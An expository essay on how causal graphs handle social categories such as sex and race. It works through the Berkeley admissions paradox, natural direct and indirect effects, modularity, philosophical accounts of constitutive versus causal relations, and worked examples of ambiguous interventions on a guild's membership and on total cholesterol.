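# Constitutive and causal relations in causal graphs of social categories

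## Causal graphs, interventions and modularity

A causal graph is a diagram in which one-way arrows join variables. Each arrow stands for a direct causal influence, and no path of arrows leads back to its starting point, so statisticians also call it a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to turn such diagrams into a method in which a researcher draws the arrows she believes exist, then works out which effects she can calculate from the data. Epidemiologists use the method to study drugs and diseases. Researchers who study discrimination, by people or by algorithms, use it with a social category such as race or sex as one of the variables.

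That last use is disputed because a graph may show as an effect of sex something that partly defines what sex is as a social category. Philosophers call the defining relation constitutive, meaning that one thing is part of what it is to be another, and distinguish it from causation. The difference matters because of how causal graphs work, which a single old data set is enough to explain.

### Admissions at Berkeley

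For the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, decided on 12,763 applications for graduate study. It admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and about 35% of the 4,321 women. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell calculated that about 277 more women would have been admitted if both sexes had had equal chances. Since faculty in each department largely made the decisions, they looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 departments they could test, four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a total shortfall of 26, and six had admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a total shortfall of 64.

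Fewer women were admitted than expected because women and men applied to different departments, not because departments treated women worse. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of the applicants to mechanical engineering, and the departments that drew many women tended to be hard for anyone to enter. When Bickel and colleagues calculated the expected number of women department by department, they found that the university had admitted 60 more than expected. A gap that appears in pooled figures but vanishes or reverses within the groups is an example of Simpson's paradox.

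They concluded that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole and that the cause lay earlier, in schooling and upbringing that "shunted" women toward crowded and badly funded fields. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) points out that even if the committees were fair, one can still call the result unfair because of what led women and men to choose different departments.

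### The graph and its equations

Let S be the applicant's sex, D the department and A the decision, with A = 1 for admission. The usual graph has three arrows: from S to D, from S to A and from D to A. Two equations express the same thing:

D = f(S)

A = g(S, D)

The right side of each equation contains the direct causes of the variable on the left. The equals sign works in only one direction. The equation determines department from sex, so changing someone's department does not change her sex. Women do not all apply to the same department, so the complete version adds a noise term to each equation for all other influences. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) write the equations this way in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*. A set of such equations, one per variable, is a structural causal model. The functions f and g can have any shape.

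The arrows a researcher leaves out are also assumptions. The graph has no arrow from A to D because the decision comes after the application. It also has no unmeasured variable that influences both department and decision, an assumption that matters below.

### Setting a variable and observing it

Pearl's notation do(X = x) stands for an intervention that sets X to the value x from outside. In the model, the intervention replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, describe an intervention as the "forced setting" of a variable by an external agent.

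Observing that X has the value x is different from intervening to set X to x, and an example with invented figures shows how large the difference can be. In the example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a university with two departments.

| | Applied | Admitted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, engineering | 700 | 420 | 60% |
| Men, English | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| **All men** | 1,000 | 510 | 51% |
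| Women, engineering | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Women, English | 800 | 240 | 30% |
| **All women** | 1,000 | 320 | 32% |

Of the 900 people who applied to engineering, 500 (56%) were admitted. This is the probability of admission given that one observes D = engineering. An intervention that sets D = engineering for everybody makes all 2,000 people apply there. If the department still admits 60% of men and 40% of women, it admits 600 men and 400 women, or 50% of applicants. The observed figure is higher because most of the people who chose engineering were men, whom the department admits at a higher rate. The intervention removes the link between sex and department, so men are no longer overrepresented among the applicants.

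Nothing in the graph causes sex (S), so observing S and setting it by intervention give the same probability of admission. On this graph, the raw gap of 19 points between 51% and 32% is therefore the total effect of sex on admission, P(A = 1 | do(S = man)) − P(A = 1 | do(S = woman)).

### Direct and indirect effects

Part of the 19 points comes from how departments treat men and women, and part from where men and women apply. There are two ways to define the first part.

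The controlled direct effect fixes the department for everybody and changes only sex:

CDE(d) = P(A = 1 | do(S = man, D = d)) − P(A = 1 | do(S = woman, D = d))

It has a separate value for each department. In the table it is 20 points for engineering and zero for English.

Someone who wants one figure for the whole university needs the natural direct effect, which Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defined for cases in which the intermediate variable should keep the value it would have had anyway. Each woman stays with the department that she would have chosen as a woman, and only the sex that enters the equation for admission changes:

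NDE = Σ_d [P(A = 1 | man, d) − P(A = 1 | woman, d)] × P(d | woman)

The sum is an average of the departmental gaps, weighted by the share of women who applied to each department. With the table's figures, it comes to 0.20 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.04, or four points, so 360 of the 1,000 women would get in instead of 320.

The natural indirect effect reverses the roles. Committees go on judging the applicants as women, but the women now spread themselves over the departments as men do:

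NIE = Σ_d P(A = 1 | woman, d) × [P(d | man) − P(d | woman)]

Here that is 0.40 × 0.5 − 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.05, or five points, and 370 women get in. This effect has no controlled version, because holding a variable constant can block the path through departments but not the direct arrow.

The direct effect of 4 points and the indirect effect of 5 do not add up to the total effect of 19. The other 10 points arise only when both changes happen at once, because 500 of the women would move to engineering, where each would gain a further 20 points from being judged as a man. Pearl proved that the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of the opposite change, from man to woman. In the table that opposite effect is −15 points, which gives 4 + 15 = 19. Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, where the size of one influence never depends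 on the level of the other.

The two figures matter for policy. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, describes an official who wants to narrow a hiring gap and must choose between making employers blind to sex and equalising education. The direct effect is relevant to the first option and the indirect effect to the second. Either figure can also mislead. Suppose that English admitted 35% of women and still 30% of men. The natural direct effect would then be 0.20 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.8, which is zero, even though both departments treat the sexes differently. Bhadane and colleagues make the general point that a zero average does not prove that each department is fair.

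### Pearl's reading of the Berkeley figures

Pearl holds that an inquiry into discrimination should look for the direct effect of sex on admission. He describes a hypothetical experiment in which all female applicants keep their choice of department but put "male" on the form. In support, he cites a 1996 ruling by a United States appeals court that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of another race or sex and all else had been equal. Researchers have since based criteria for fair algorithms on effects of this kind.

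On this reading, comparing admission rates within departments was right, but the size of the gap depends on how the departments are weighted. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, weighted the admission rates of the six largest departments by the total number of applicants to each and got 39% for men and 43% for women. The natural direct effect instead weights the departments by where the women applied, which makes the average gap in the same six departments almost exactly zero. Most of the difference between the two results comes from one department, which admitted 82% of women and 62% of men but received applications from only 108 of the 1,835 women.

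All this assumes that no hidden variable influences both department and decision. The statistician William Kruskal objected to the original analysis on that ground, using the applicant's state of residence as his example. Technical preparation could be another such variable. If only unusually well-prepared women applied to engineering, equal admission rates there would conceal worse treatment. Bhadane and colleagues allowed for such a hidden cause in the model and asked whether the data from the six departments then rule out a graph with no direct arrow from sex to admission. They drew a million samples from the distributions that the data make plausible, and none ruled it out. Since graphs with and without the arrow can both account for the figures, they call the fairness of the admissions "undecidable" from these data.

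Kruskal's worry concerns a missing variable, and better data could in principle settle it. The dispute over social categories rests on a different kind of assumption.

### Modularity

In every calculation above, one equation changed while the other stayed the same. Modularity is the assumption that an intervention could replace any one equation in the model and leave all the others unchanged. The philosopher James Woodward uses the same idea to decide whether two mechanisms are distinct. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) quotes his requirement that distinct mechanisms be "changeable (in principle) independently of one another". *What Is a Mechanism?* (Woodward, 2002) already includes this requirement in its definition of a mechanism.

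The change need only be possible in principle, so nobody has to be able to carry it out. Pearl has replied to critics of modularity that a model may contain interventions for which no tool exists. Even so, not everyone accepts the assumption. Cartwright (2001), a philosopher of science, says the idea behind it is that whatever value one effect has, every value of the others must remain possible. She denies that all causal systems are like that. One of her examples is the flow of gas in a carburettor, whose equations she thinks are too entangled for anyone to alter one alone.

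Separating direct from indirect effects requires modularity. To get the natural direct effect, the calculation feeds "woman" into f, so that the applicants choose departments as women do, and "man" into g. To get the indirect effect, it feeds "man" into f and "woman" into g. Both calculations assume that g stays the same however the relation between sex and department changes.

Suppose modularity fails because the engineers in the table admit only 40% of women when women are rare among their applicants, but would admit 60% if women applied as often as men. The formula still gives an indirect effect of five points, since it uses the 40% in the table. But if women did apply as men do, 420 would get into engineering and 90 into English, for a total of 510 women and a gain of 19 points. So without modularity, the formula can still be calculated, but the five points are not the effect of anything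 that could happen.

For a single applicant the assumption seems harmless, since one more woman applying to engineering will hardly change how engineers see women. It is much harder to believe when everybody changes at once, and a claim about the effect of sex in a society concerns everybody. A modeller might still handle the engineering case by adding a variable for the share of women among applicants. This works because the share of women and the engineers' attitudes are separate things, and one influences the other.

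Sex and choice of field are less clearly separate in that way. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that they are not, and that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex is as a social status. If choosing one department over another is part of what sex means socially, and not only an effect of it, it is unclear what the direct effect of sex measures.

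## What a constitutive relation is and how it differs from a causal one

To decide whether choosing a department is an effect of sex or part of what sex means, we need to distinguish causal relations from constitutive ones. A thrown rock causes a window to break, but having three sides does not cause a shape to be a triangle. The relation between having three sides and being a triangle is constitutive, because being a triangle consists in having three sides.

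Causal and constitutive relations usually differ in four ways. First, a cause normally comes before its effect, while Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe constitutive relations as synchronous, meaning that they hold at a given moment. Second, a cause and its effect exist separately, so the throw could have happened without the break. Third, causes and constituents answer different "why" questions. Finally, a causal link can fail without any word changing its meaning. If the glass had been tougher, the window would have survived, and "throw" and "break" would still mean what they mean now. A constitutive link cannot fail in that way, because a figure without a third side is not a triangle at all.

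### Water, August and red

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's example of a water molecule shows that the marks must be applied carefully. The molecule consists of one oxygen atom bonded to two hydrogen atoms. It is exactly as old as this bonded arrangement, because once the atoms have bonded, nothing further has to happen for there to be water. The atoms themselves can look like causes because they can be far older than the molecule. The chemical reaction that brought them together took time and caused the molecule to exist, so the molecule has both a causal history and a constitution. If it loses a hydrogen atom, what remains is a different substance.

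If summer in the Northern Hemisphere means June, July and August, then August partly constitutes summer rather than causing it. No event could change that unless people redefined one of the words. The link between August and warm weather is causal, and August would still be August if the weather were cold.

The example of crimson and red comes from *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025), which discusses a bird that has learned to peck at red objects of any shade. A crimson object is already red, and nobody can repaint it blue while leaving it crimson. But the object's colour and the bird's pecking are separate, because a trainer could bribe the bird to peck at something else without changing what "red" means. A constituent need not be necessary for what it constitutes, since scarlet things are red without being crimson.

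Causal and constitutive questions are easy to confuse because both can ask "why" and be answered with "because". Jansson (2016), in *When Are Structural Equation Models Apt?*, discusses the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta's example of someone at a conference asking why a conference is occurring. A causal answer would describe the events of the previous year that led to it, while a constitutive answer would describe what people are doing in the building that makes the gathering a conference.

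### One Catholic and Catholicism

Social categories require a further distinction between the individual level, which concerns what makes a person a member of a category, and the kind level, which concerns what makes the category what it is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain the difference with religion. "Why is John Catholic?" can be a question about causes, such as his parents raising him in the faith or his uncle Len persuading him. It can also be a question about what his being Catholic consists in, which is believing in the resurrection of Christ and going to Mass. Likewise, "Why is there Catholicism?" can be a question about the history of the Church or about the doctrines and practices that make the religion what it is.

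The marks can give different results for an individual and for the category. In Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's example, Clara has not attended Mass since she was six and is still a Catholic. A convert may even start attending because she has joined, which makes attendance an effect of membership. But if the Church had never had the Mass, "Catholic" would be the name of a different religion. Mass can therefore help to constitute the category even though not every member attends, and Clara's case does not show that Mass is merely an effect of being Catholic.

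The philosopher Brian Epstein makes a similar distinction between grounds, the facts by which a person meets the conditions for membership, and anchors, the facts that set those conditions. *Anchoring versus Grounding* (Epstein, 2019) uses the example of the war crimes case against the Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladić. Whether he ordered the Srebrenica massacre is a matter of grounds, while the decisions that established what counts as a war crime are anchors. The metaphysician Schaffer thinks anchoring is just another case of grounding. Even if he is right, the question of what Mladić did is still separate from the question about the law.

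Race and neighbourhood are harder to sort than Catholicism and Mass. Race can affect where people live through ordinary causes, as when a landlord turns a Black family away. The refusal comes before the family settles at an address, and the landlord could have accepted them without changing what "Black" means. A Black family that moves to a mostly white suburb stays Black. But these cases don't settle the kind-level question of whether the race would be the same category if it had never had anything to do with where people live. Two people can agree on every fact about who lives where and still disagree on this question, because they disagree about what a race is.

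### Causal and constitutive construction

The philosopher Sally Haslanger separates two meanings of the claim that race or gender is "socially constructed". *Kinds of Social Construction* (2014), an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, defines both. Something is causally constructed as an F if social factors play a significant role in causing it to have the features that make it count as an F. It is constitutively constructed as an F if one cannot define what it is to be an F without referring to social relations. The handout's examples of constitutive construction are wives, professors, landlords and presidents.

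In *How Race Is Socially Constructed*, Franklin repeats an example of the difference from the philosopher Esa Diaz-Leon: social factors are responsible for the existence of watches, but the definition of a watch need not mention them, whereas the definition of a landlord must. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Metaphysics* (2007) adds that even if all landlords, and only landlords, had a mole behind the left ear, having the mole would not be what it is to be a landlord. Perfect correlation therefore does not prove constitution. Social causes do not prove it either. The average difference in height between men and women depends partly on norms about food and exercise, but height is still a physical property.

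Haslanger's main case is gender. In *Gender and Race*, Haslanger (2000) proposes that a person is a woman if and only if three conditions hold. First, people regularly observe or imagine her to have bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction. Second, the dominant ideology of her society marks people with such features as suited to positions that are in fact subordinate. Third, these two facts play a role in her systematic subordination. The definition of a man is parallel, with privilege in place of subordination. Haslanger intends the definition as a tool for fighting injustice and does not claim that it captures the ordinary meaning of the word. She accepts that a female who was not subordinated would not be a woman in this sense, and she hopes for a day when there are no more women, though there would still be females.

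Haslanger's constitutive definition contains a causal relation. People's perception of someone as female helps to cause her subordination, and the two are distinct, so an arrow from perceived sex to subordination represents a cause. But subordination is part of being a woman as Haslanger defines it, so an arrow from gender to subordination represents part of the definition. A variable labeled "gender" in a data set might be either perceived sex or gender in Haslanger's sense.

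Haslanger defines race along the same lines. A group is racialized when its members have a subordinate or privileged position and are marked for that position by bodily features that people take as signs of ancestry in some region. Whether a group is a race therefore depends on the time and place. Her examples are the Italians, the Germans and the Irish, who were once racialized in the United States but no longer are.

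### Thin and thick constructionism about race

Constructionists disagree about how much of social life belongs in the definition of a race. Mossé and colleagues describe thin constructionism as the view that race is causally but not constitutively constructed. Only appearance and ancestry make someone a member, and society gives these features their importance. Thick constructionists hold that social facts are also part of what makes a person a member. Mossé and colleagues list the constituents that three of them have proposed:

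| | What makes up a person's race |
|---|---|
| Charles Mills | Bodily appearance, ancestry, the person's own awareness of that ancestry, public awareness of it, culture, experience, self-identification |
| Paul Taylor | Appearance, ancestry, and social position with respect to conditions that correlate with them, such as employment, insurance and housing |
| Ian Haney-López | Chance (bodily form and ancestry), context (the social setting) and choice (the everyday decisions of life) |

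The accounts in the table treat neighbourhood differently. Taylor explicitly includes housing. Haney-López could count a person's address among their everyday decisions. Mills leaves neighbourhood out, except perhaps as part of culture or experience. So a modeller who accepts thick constructionism cannot tell which arrows from race are suspect until she chooses a particular account.

An obvious objection to thick accounts is that they seem to let people change race by moving house or enrolling at a historically Black university. Mossé and colleagues reply that a feature can partly constitute race even if changing that feature isn't enough to change a person's race, just as a Catholic can skip Mass and still be Catholic. They add that such choices have racial meaning even when the person's race stays the same, and so arguably help constitute race. This second reply is weaker, because effects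 and signs of race can have racial meaning too.

Both sides appeal to people who pass as members of another race. Mossé and colleagues think that passing is hard to explain if race is only a matter of appearance and ancestry, since people who pass seem to have some control over their race. Franklin draws the opposite conclusion because people say that a man passes for white but is Black, which would make little sense if his race were a matter of how others see him. These cases cannot settle the dispute, since part of the dispute is whether passing changes a person's race.

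Other philosophers define race without social facts. Franklin quotes Jorge Garcia, who holds that his race, if he has one, must be "something in me" that society's opinions do not affect. Michael Hardimon defines races roughly by ancestry. Quayshawn Spencer has identified races with human continental populations, which are genetic clusters that may overlap, though he later accepted several notions of race at once. On any of these definitions, race and neighbourhood are separate, and an arrow between them can be causal. Kwame Anthony Appiah and Naomi Zack are sceptical that races exist. If they are right, a variable called "race" has to stand for something else, such as the belief that a person belongs to a race.

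Franklin argues that a race can be socially constructed without having any social fact in its definition. On his account, a property is socially constructed if it matters to explanations, above all scientific ones, because of the way society is organised. Suppose that a society mistreated people born under certain zodiac signs. A person's sign would help to explain their income and would therefore be socially constructed, although its definition would be purely astronomical. If race is like that, its being socially constructed is no reason to remove an arrow from race to income. The objection to the arrow depends on the narrower and more contested claim that race is constitutively constructed.

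### The box on the form

In Pearl's imagined experiment at Berkeley, women keep their choice of department but put "male" on the form, which changes a record of their sex. A tick in a box for race is also a record, and it has the features of a possible cause of the admissions decision. The applicant makes it before anyone reads the form, and it can differ from her race, by mistake or on purpose. It may help to explain the committee's decision, and a committee that ignored it would not change what any race is. So the tick can be a variable with an arrow to the decision, even if the applicant's race is not separate from the school and address she enters on the same form.

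The effect of the tick is not necessarily the effect of race. A thirty-year-old has lived with other people's responses to her race since childhood, and ticking a different box would not change that. Although the tick is separate from the individual's race, its influence depends on race as a social category, since the committee would learn nothing from a tick beside an invented word.

If a state assigned race by entry in an official register, the entry would constitute a person's legal race, and correcting it would change that race. A tick on an ordinary application form is only evidence of a race the applicant already has. This holds even on Mills's account, where self-identification is a constituent of race, because the tick merely expresses that self-identification.

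### When one feature is both constituent and cause

Even if a low social position is part of being Black, being Black can also lead to a low social position at a later time. Mossé and colleagues consider an employer deciding whether to interview an applicant. Such decisions may help to constitute race, but this one has not happened yet when the employer reads the application, so it cannot be part of the applicant's race at that point. They conclude that the link between race and future social positions is better represented as causal.

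Let P₁ and R₁ be a person's social position and race this year, and P₂ and R₂ her position and race next year. On a thick account, P₁ partly constitutes R₁. Employers respond to R₁, and their refusals help cause P₂, which in turn partly constitutes R₂. The apparent circle between race and position is then a sequence of alternating causal and constitutive steps. Religion can work the same way. A boy becomes a believer because his uncle takes him to Mass, and going to Mass is afterwards part of his being Catholic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar sequence for gender, in which adults classify a child as female and treat her accordingly, and this treatment helps make her a woman in the social sense.

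An effect of one thing can be a constituent of another. In *Constructing race*, Mallon (2018) discusses a version of constructionism on which race is constituted not by the concepts people use to classify one another, but by the consequences of using those concepts. On that view, the arrow from classification to poverty is causal, but the arrow from race to poverty is suspect because poverty may partly constitute race.

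Dating the variables works only to the extent that the dates are clear. Haslanger's condition is that people observe or imagine certain features "regularly and for the most part", which happens over a period of time, not at a single moment. A single hiring decision falls clearly after the years in which an applicant acquired her social position. But her race during thirty years of employment does not come clearly before or after that employment, so a study of lifetime earnings cannot use dates to separate the two.

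### Is constitution a kind of causation?

Some metaphysicians think constitutive and causal relations are closely akin. They call the constitutive one grounding, the relation between a fact and the more basic facts in virtue of which it holds. Griffith (2017), in *Social Construction and Grounding*, uses grounding to analyse social construction, including that of gender and race. Jonathan Schaffer argues that causation links the world across time and grounding links it across levels, and he describes both with structural equations. Wilson (2018), in *Metaphysical Causation*, goes further and argues that grounding is a type of causation.

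Wilson's case rests on the similarities between causal and constitutive relations. The equation E = C can describe Suzy throwing a rock at a window, where C is whether she throws and E is whether the window smashes. It can also describe a brick's colour, where C is whether the brick is red and E is whether it is coloured. Both relations also raise some of the same puzzles. If two guards shoot a prisoner at once, either shot is enough to kill him, just as a gram of arsenic and a gram of strychnine in the same potion are each enough to make it poisonous. People also mix the two relations without noticing. They say that a delivery in cricket caused the batsman to be out, although the delivery causes the ball to hit the wicket and the rules make that count as out.

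Even if constitutive and causal relations belong together, we still need a way to tell them apart, and timing is an unreliable test. Bernstein, in *Grounding is not Causation*, mentions an iron ball resting on a cushion. The ball causes the hollow while the hollow is there, but the ball is not part of what it is to be a hollow, so simultaneity does not prove constitution. Baron, Miller and Tallant (2020), in *Grounding at a distance*, propose a weaker test, that a chain of causes, unlike a chain of grounds, needs time to run through its links.

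Wilson uses laws of nature to distinguish ordinary causation from grounding. If a law connects the two facts, the link is ordinary causation, and if no law does, it is grounding. This works for the ball and the cushion, which physical laws connect, but it helps less with race and neighbourhood. To say whether a law connects those two, we would already need to know whether the connection depends on how people behave or on what a race is, which was the original question. *Classifying Dependencies* calls the distinction between causing and grounding "surprisingly slippery", and Wilson allows for borderline cases.

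Bernstein denies that the two relations are even substantially alike. Whether a cause produces its effect can be a matter of chance, but grounds guarantee what they ground. Once the physical facts are fixed, for example, chance plays no part in whether an object is coloured. She also observes that a god who had made the grounds would not have to do anything more to make what they ground, whereas a god who had made a cause would still have to make the effect. This second point gives a useful test for social categories. According to a thick constructionist, once someone's appearance, ancestry, upbringing and treatment are in place, nothing more has to happen for her to have her race, but the landlord's refusal would still have to happen.

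Causal modellers usually require independent fixability, which means that every combination of the variables' values must be possible. Wilson gives this up for grounding, since nobody could make a brick red and leave it without colour, and he accepts models with impossible interventions. For users of causal graphs, this concession matters more than the name of the relation, because calling a constitutive link "causal" does not give it the property that the calculations in the Berkeley example relied on. Kathrin Koslicki doubts, in *Where Grounding and Causation Part Ways*, that structural equations carry over smoothly from causation to grounding. Andersen (2023), in *Running Causation Aground*, argues that causation supports strong inferences only because the concept is narrow, and that widening it to include grounding weakens them.

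Wilson reports that Elizabeth Barnes and Naomi Thompson deny that dependence always runs in one direction. In Thompson's example, any two of a uniform body's mass, density and volume determine the third, so it seems arbitrary to call any one of them derived. Mossé and colleagues consider a similar view of social categories, on which race, class and gender all help to constitute one another. They respond that a modeller could treat race as a summary of class and gender for one purpose, and gender as a summary of class and race for another.

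That answer gives a usable model for each purpose but no single graph of all three. Wilson counters that causes might also form loops, in stories about time travel. But ordinary feedback, such as poverty worsening health and illness deepening poverty, stops being a loop once the variables have dates. If race and class constitute each other at the same moment, dates cannot separate them, and a graph without loops cannot show both directions.

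## What goes wrong when a category and its defining features are both variables

A graph without loops can still fail if its variables include both a category and the features that define that category. People disagree about what defines race or gender, so an invented category with an agreed definition shows the problem more clearly.

Suppose that a guild keeps no register. A person counts as a member (C = 1) if they have at least two of three features: a trade licence (F1), their own tools (F2) and regular attendance at meetings (F3). Everyone else is a non-member (C = 0). An employer hires applicants (Y = 1) with a probability that follows a simple formula:

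P(Y = 1) = 0.1 + 0.3 F1 + 0.1 F2

A licence adds 30 points to an applicant's chance, tools add 10, and attending meetings adds nothing. All eight combinations of features are equally common. Three digits give a person's profile in the order licence, tools, attendance, so 110 is someone who has a licence and tools but does not attend meetings.

| Profile | Member? | Chance of getting the job |
|---|---|---|
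| 000 | No | 0.1 |
| 100 | No | 0.4 |
| 010 | No | 0.2 |
| 001 | No | 0.1 |
| 110 | Yes | 0.5 |
| 101 | Yes | 0.4 |
| 011 | Yes | 0.2 |
| 111 | Yes | 0.5 |

Members have an average chance of 0.4 and non-members 0.2. A researcher who suspects the employer of favouring the guild might ask, as Pearl did about the gap at Berkeley, how much of this gap is a direct effect of membership.

### Holding the features fixed

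The researcher finds the controlled direct effect by fixing all the other variables and changing only membership. For profile 110, she compares the chance of the outcome for members and non-members with these features. The chance is 0.5 for members but undefined for non-members, because anyone with a licence and tools is a member by definition. Every other profile also determines membership, so the direct effect is undefined for all of them. The natural direct effect is an average of these differences, so it is undefined too.

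The problem comes from what "direct cause" means in this framework. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while separate interventions hold all the other variables at some value. This makes sense only if the variables meet Woodward's requirement of independent fixability, which means that every combination of their values must be possible. The three features meet this requirement, since all eight combinations can occur. Adding C gives sixteen combinations, but the definition of C allows only eight, so the four variables together do not meet it.

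Failing this requirement is much worse than being hard to carry out. In the encyclopedia's example, perhaps no physical process could move the moon without also disturbing the tides in some other way, but we can still use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would do if the moon were elsewhere. We could not use any theory to work out how often the employer would hire a non-member with profile 110, because the definition rules out such a person.

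A modeller could answer that do(C = 0) only replaces the equation for C, so she can compute the result whether or not the situation is possible. The encyclopedia calls this a "setting" conception of intervention and shows how permissive it is. With a variable that equals 0 for kittens and 1 for lizards, the same operation makes being a kitten a cause of warm blood, although nobody has a coherent idea of turning a lizard into a kitten. In the guild, the operation correctly computes a chance of 0.5 for a non-member with profile 110, but there is no such person.

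### Empty cells and a coefficient of zero

The same contradiction leaves gaps in the data. Estimating an effect while holding other variables constant requires positivity, which means that each value of the cause must have a nonzero probability at every combination of the other variables' values. Otherwise there is nobody to compare. In the guild data, each of the eight profiles contains only members or only non-members, so half of the sixteen combinations of profile and membership are empty.

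Cells can also be empty by accident. If no woman had applied to mechanical engineering at Berkeley in 1973, nobody could have compared women's and men's admission rates there, but applicants in later years could have filled the gap. In the guild example, however, even a sample of a million members and non-members would leave the same eight cells empty.

Regression software will still produce estimates if the researcher regresses hiring on C and all three features. The coefficients are 0.3 for the licence, 0.1 for tools and zero for attendance. The coefficient on membership is exactly zero, because the employer's formula gives every applicant's chance of being hired without using membership. Researchers commonly read a zero coefficient on a category as a finding of no discrimination.

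No member has the same features as any non-member, so the software can calculate this coefficient only because the regression assumes that the effects of the features add up. The software first removes from C whatever a linear formula in the features can predict, then checks whether the remainder is correlated with hiring. The remainder is positive for people with no features or two, and negative for people with one or three, so the coefficient depends on comparing profiles 000, 110, 101 and 011 with profiles 100, 010, 001 and 111. The coefficient is zero because both groups have an average chance of being hired of 0.3. But both groups contain members and non-members, so this is not the comparison the researcher had in mind.

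Other employers would produce a coefficient above zero. Suppose one adds 10 percentage points to the hiring chance of anyone with at least two features. The regression then gives membership a coefficient of 0.1. We can say that this employer rewards membership or that it rewards having at least two features. Both descriptions predict the same chance for every profile, so no amount of hiring data could distinguish them.

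The coefficient also depends on which features the researcher includes as controls:

| Controls | Coefficient on membership |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Attendance | 0.27 |
| Licence | 0.07 |
| Licence and tools | 0 |

Researchers usually add controls to remove bias from their estimate of a single effect, but here each choice of controls changes which effect they are estimating. The coefficient on the category falls to zero once they have controlled for everything about membership that the employer cares about.

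### Making someone a member

She could stop holding the features fixed and ask for the total effect of making someone a member. But four profiles count as membership, and their chances are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. Setting C = 1 is therefore an ambiguous intervention, because she could do it in several ways with different results.

A non-member with profile 100 has a chance of 0.4. If she buys tools, she becomes a member and her chance rises to 0.5. If she starts going to meetings instead, she becomes a member but her chance stays at 0.4. If she does both but lets her licence lapse, her profile becomes 011. She is then a member, but her chance has fallen to 0.2, even though members on average do twice as well as non-members.

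We could rule out the last case by allowing only the smallest change that makes someone a member, but the gain for profile 100 would still be either 10 points or none. For profile 010, the gain would be 30 points with a licence and none with attendance.

Leaving some features out of the graph does not help much. If the model contains only C and the licence, independent fixability holds, since members and non-members can both have or lack licences. This removes the contradiction, but setting C = 1 for someone with a licence can still give 0.5 or 0.4, depending on variables omitted from the graph.

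If the model leaves out only one defining feature, the effect of membership with the rest held fixed can be just the effect of that feature. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, makes this point about any total with two components. If we hold one component fixed, intervening on the total is just intervening on the other. In the guild, someone with tools who skips meetings can become a member only by getting a licence, so the "effect of membership" for her is the effect of the licence, 30 points. For someone with a licence who skips meetings, it is the effect of tools, 10 points. For someone with a licence and no tools, it is the effect of attendance, which is zero.

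### Total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, found the same ambiguity in a medical example. Total cholesterol is made up of LDL and HDL. In their simplified example, which uses invented figures, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
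| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Setting total cholesterol to medium gives a heart disease risk of 10% if HDL is high and LDL is low, or 80% if LDL is high and HDL is low. In their example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, and the risk in the whole population is about 48%. Moving everyone to medium could therefore greatly reduce heart disease or greatly increase it. Among people who already have medium cholesterol, the risk is about 61% because most of them have high LDL, but that figure doesn't predict the result of either way of moving everyone to medium.

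A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. If its drug produced high HDL and low LDL, the measured risk at medium cholesterol would be 10%, and the results would not show that another drug could produce the same total with a risk of 80%. Randomisation makes the groups of patients comparable, but different ways of changing cholesterol can still carry different risks. Spirtes and Scheines consider it more honest to report the whole range or to answer "can't tell". One could also assign probabilities to the different ways of reaching the total.

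An intervention on a summary variable can have an unambiguous effect. Spirtes and Scheines change the figures so that the risk of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 for low, medium or high total cholesterol, however the total is made up. Setting total cholesterol to medium then always gives a risk of 0.3, and they call this effect determinate. The same intervention still has an ambiguous effect on another disease in their example, which depends on HDL alone. The risk of that disease is 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when it is high, and setting total cholesterol to medium could give either figure.

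The guild example has a similar exception. If an employer hired 40% of members and 20% of non-members whatever their features, every way of becoming a member would have the same effect on hiring. A researcher with data on the features can check for this, because the features should then not help predict which members get the job. With the original employer they do, since members with a licence have an average chance of 0.47 and those without one have a chance of 0.2.

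Ambiguity can also cause errors in software that searches data for causal structure. Suppose the data cover only total cholesterol, heart disease and two other diseases, one caused by HDL and one by LDL. Spirtes and Scheines show that if the search assumes unambiguous interventions, it will return the result that changing total cholesterol has no effect on the disease that HDL causes. But a drug that raised total cholesterol by raising HDL would increase that disease. If the search allows for ambiguity, it returns "can't tell" instead.

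Definitions can even create correlations that have no causal explanation. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, describes two particles whose positions are independent. He defines one variable as twice the first position plus the second, and another as the first position plus twice the second. These variables have a correlation of 0.8, though neither causes the other. They also have no common cause, since both redescribe the positions at the same moment.

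For particles, the positions seem to be the real variables and the mixtures do not, because particles occupy separate places, so something can act on one and not the other. Spirtes doubts that this argument carries over to psychology, biology or social science, where the relevant properties often belong to the same thing, as inflation and GDP belong to one economy. A drug, for example, might well change total cholesterol without changing the difference between the levels of the two kinds.

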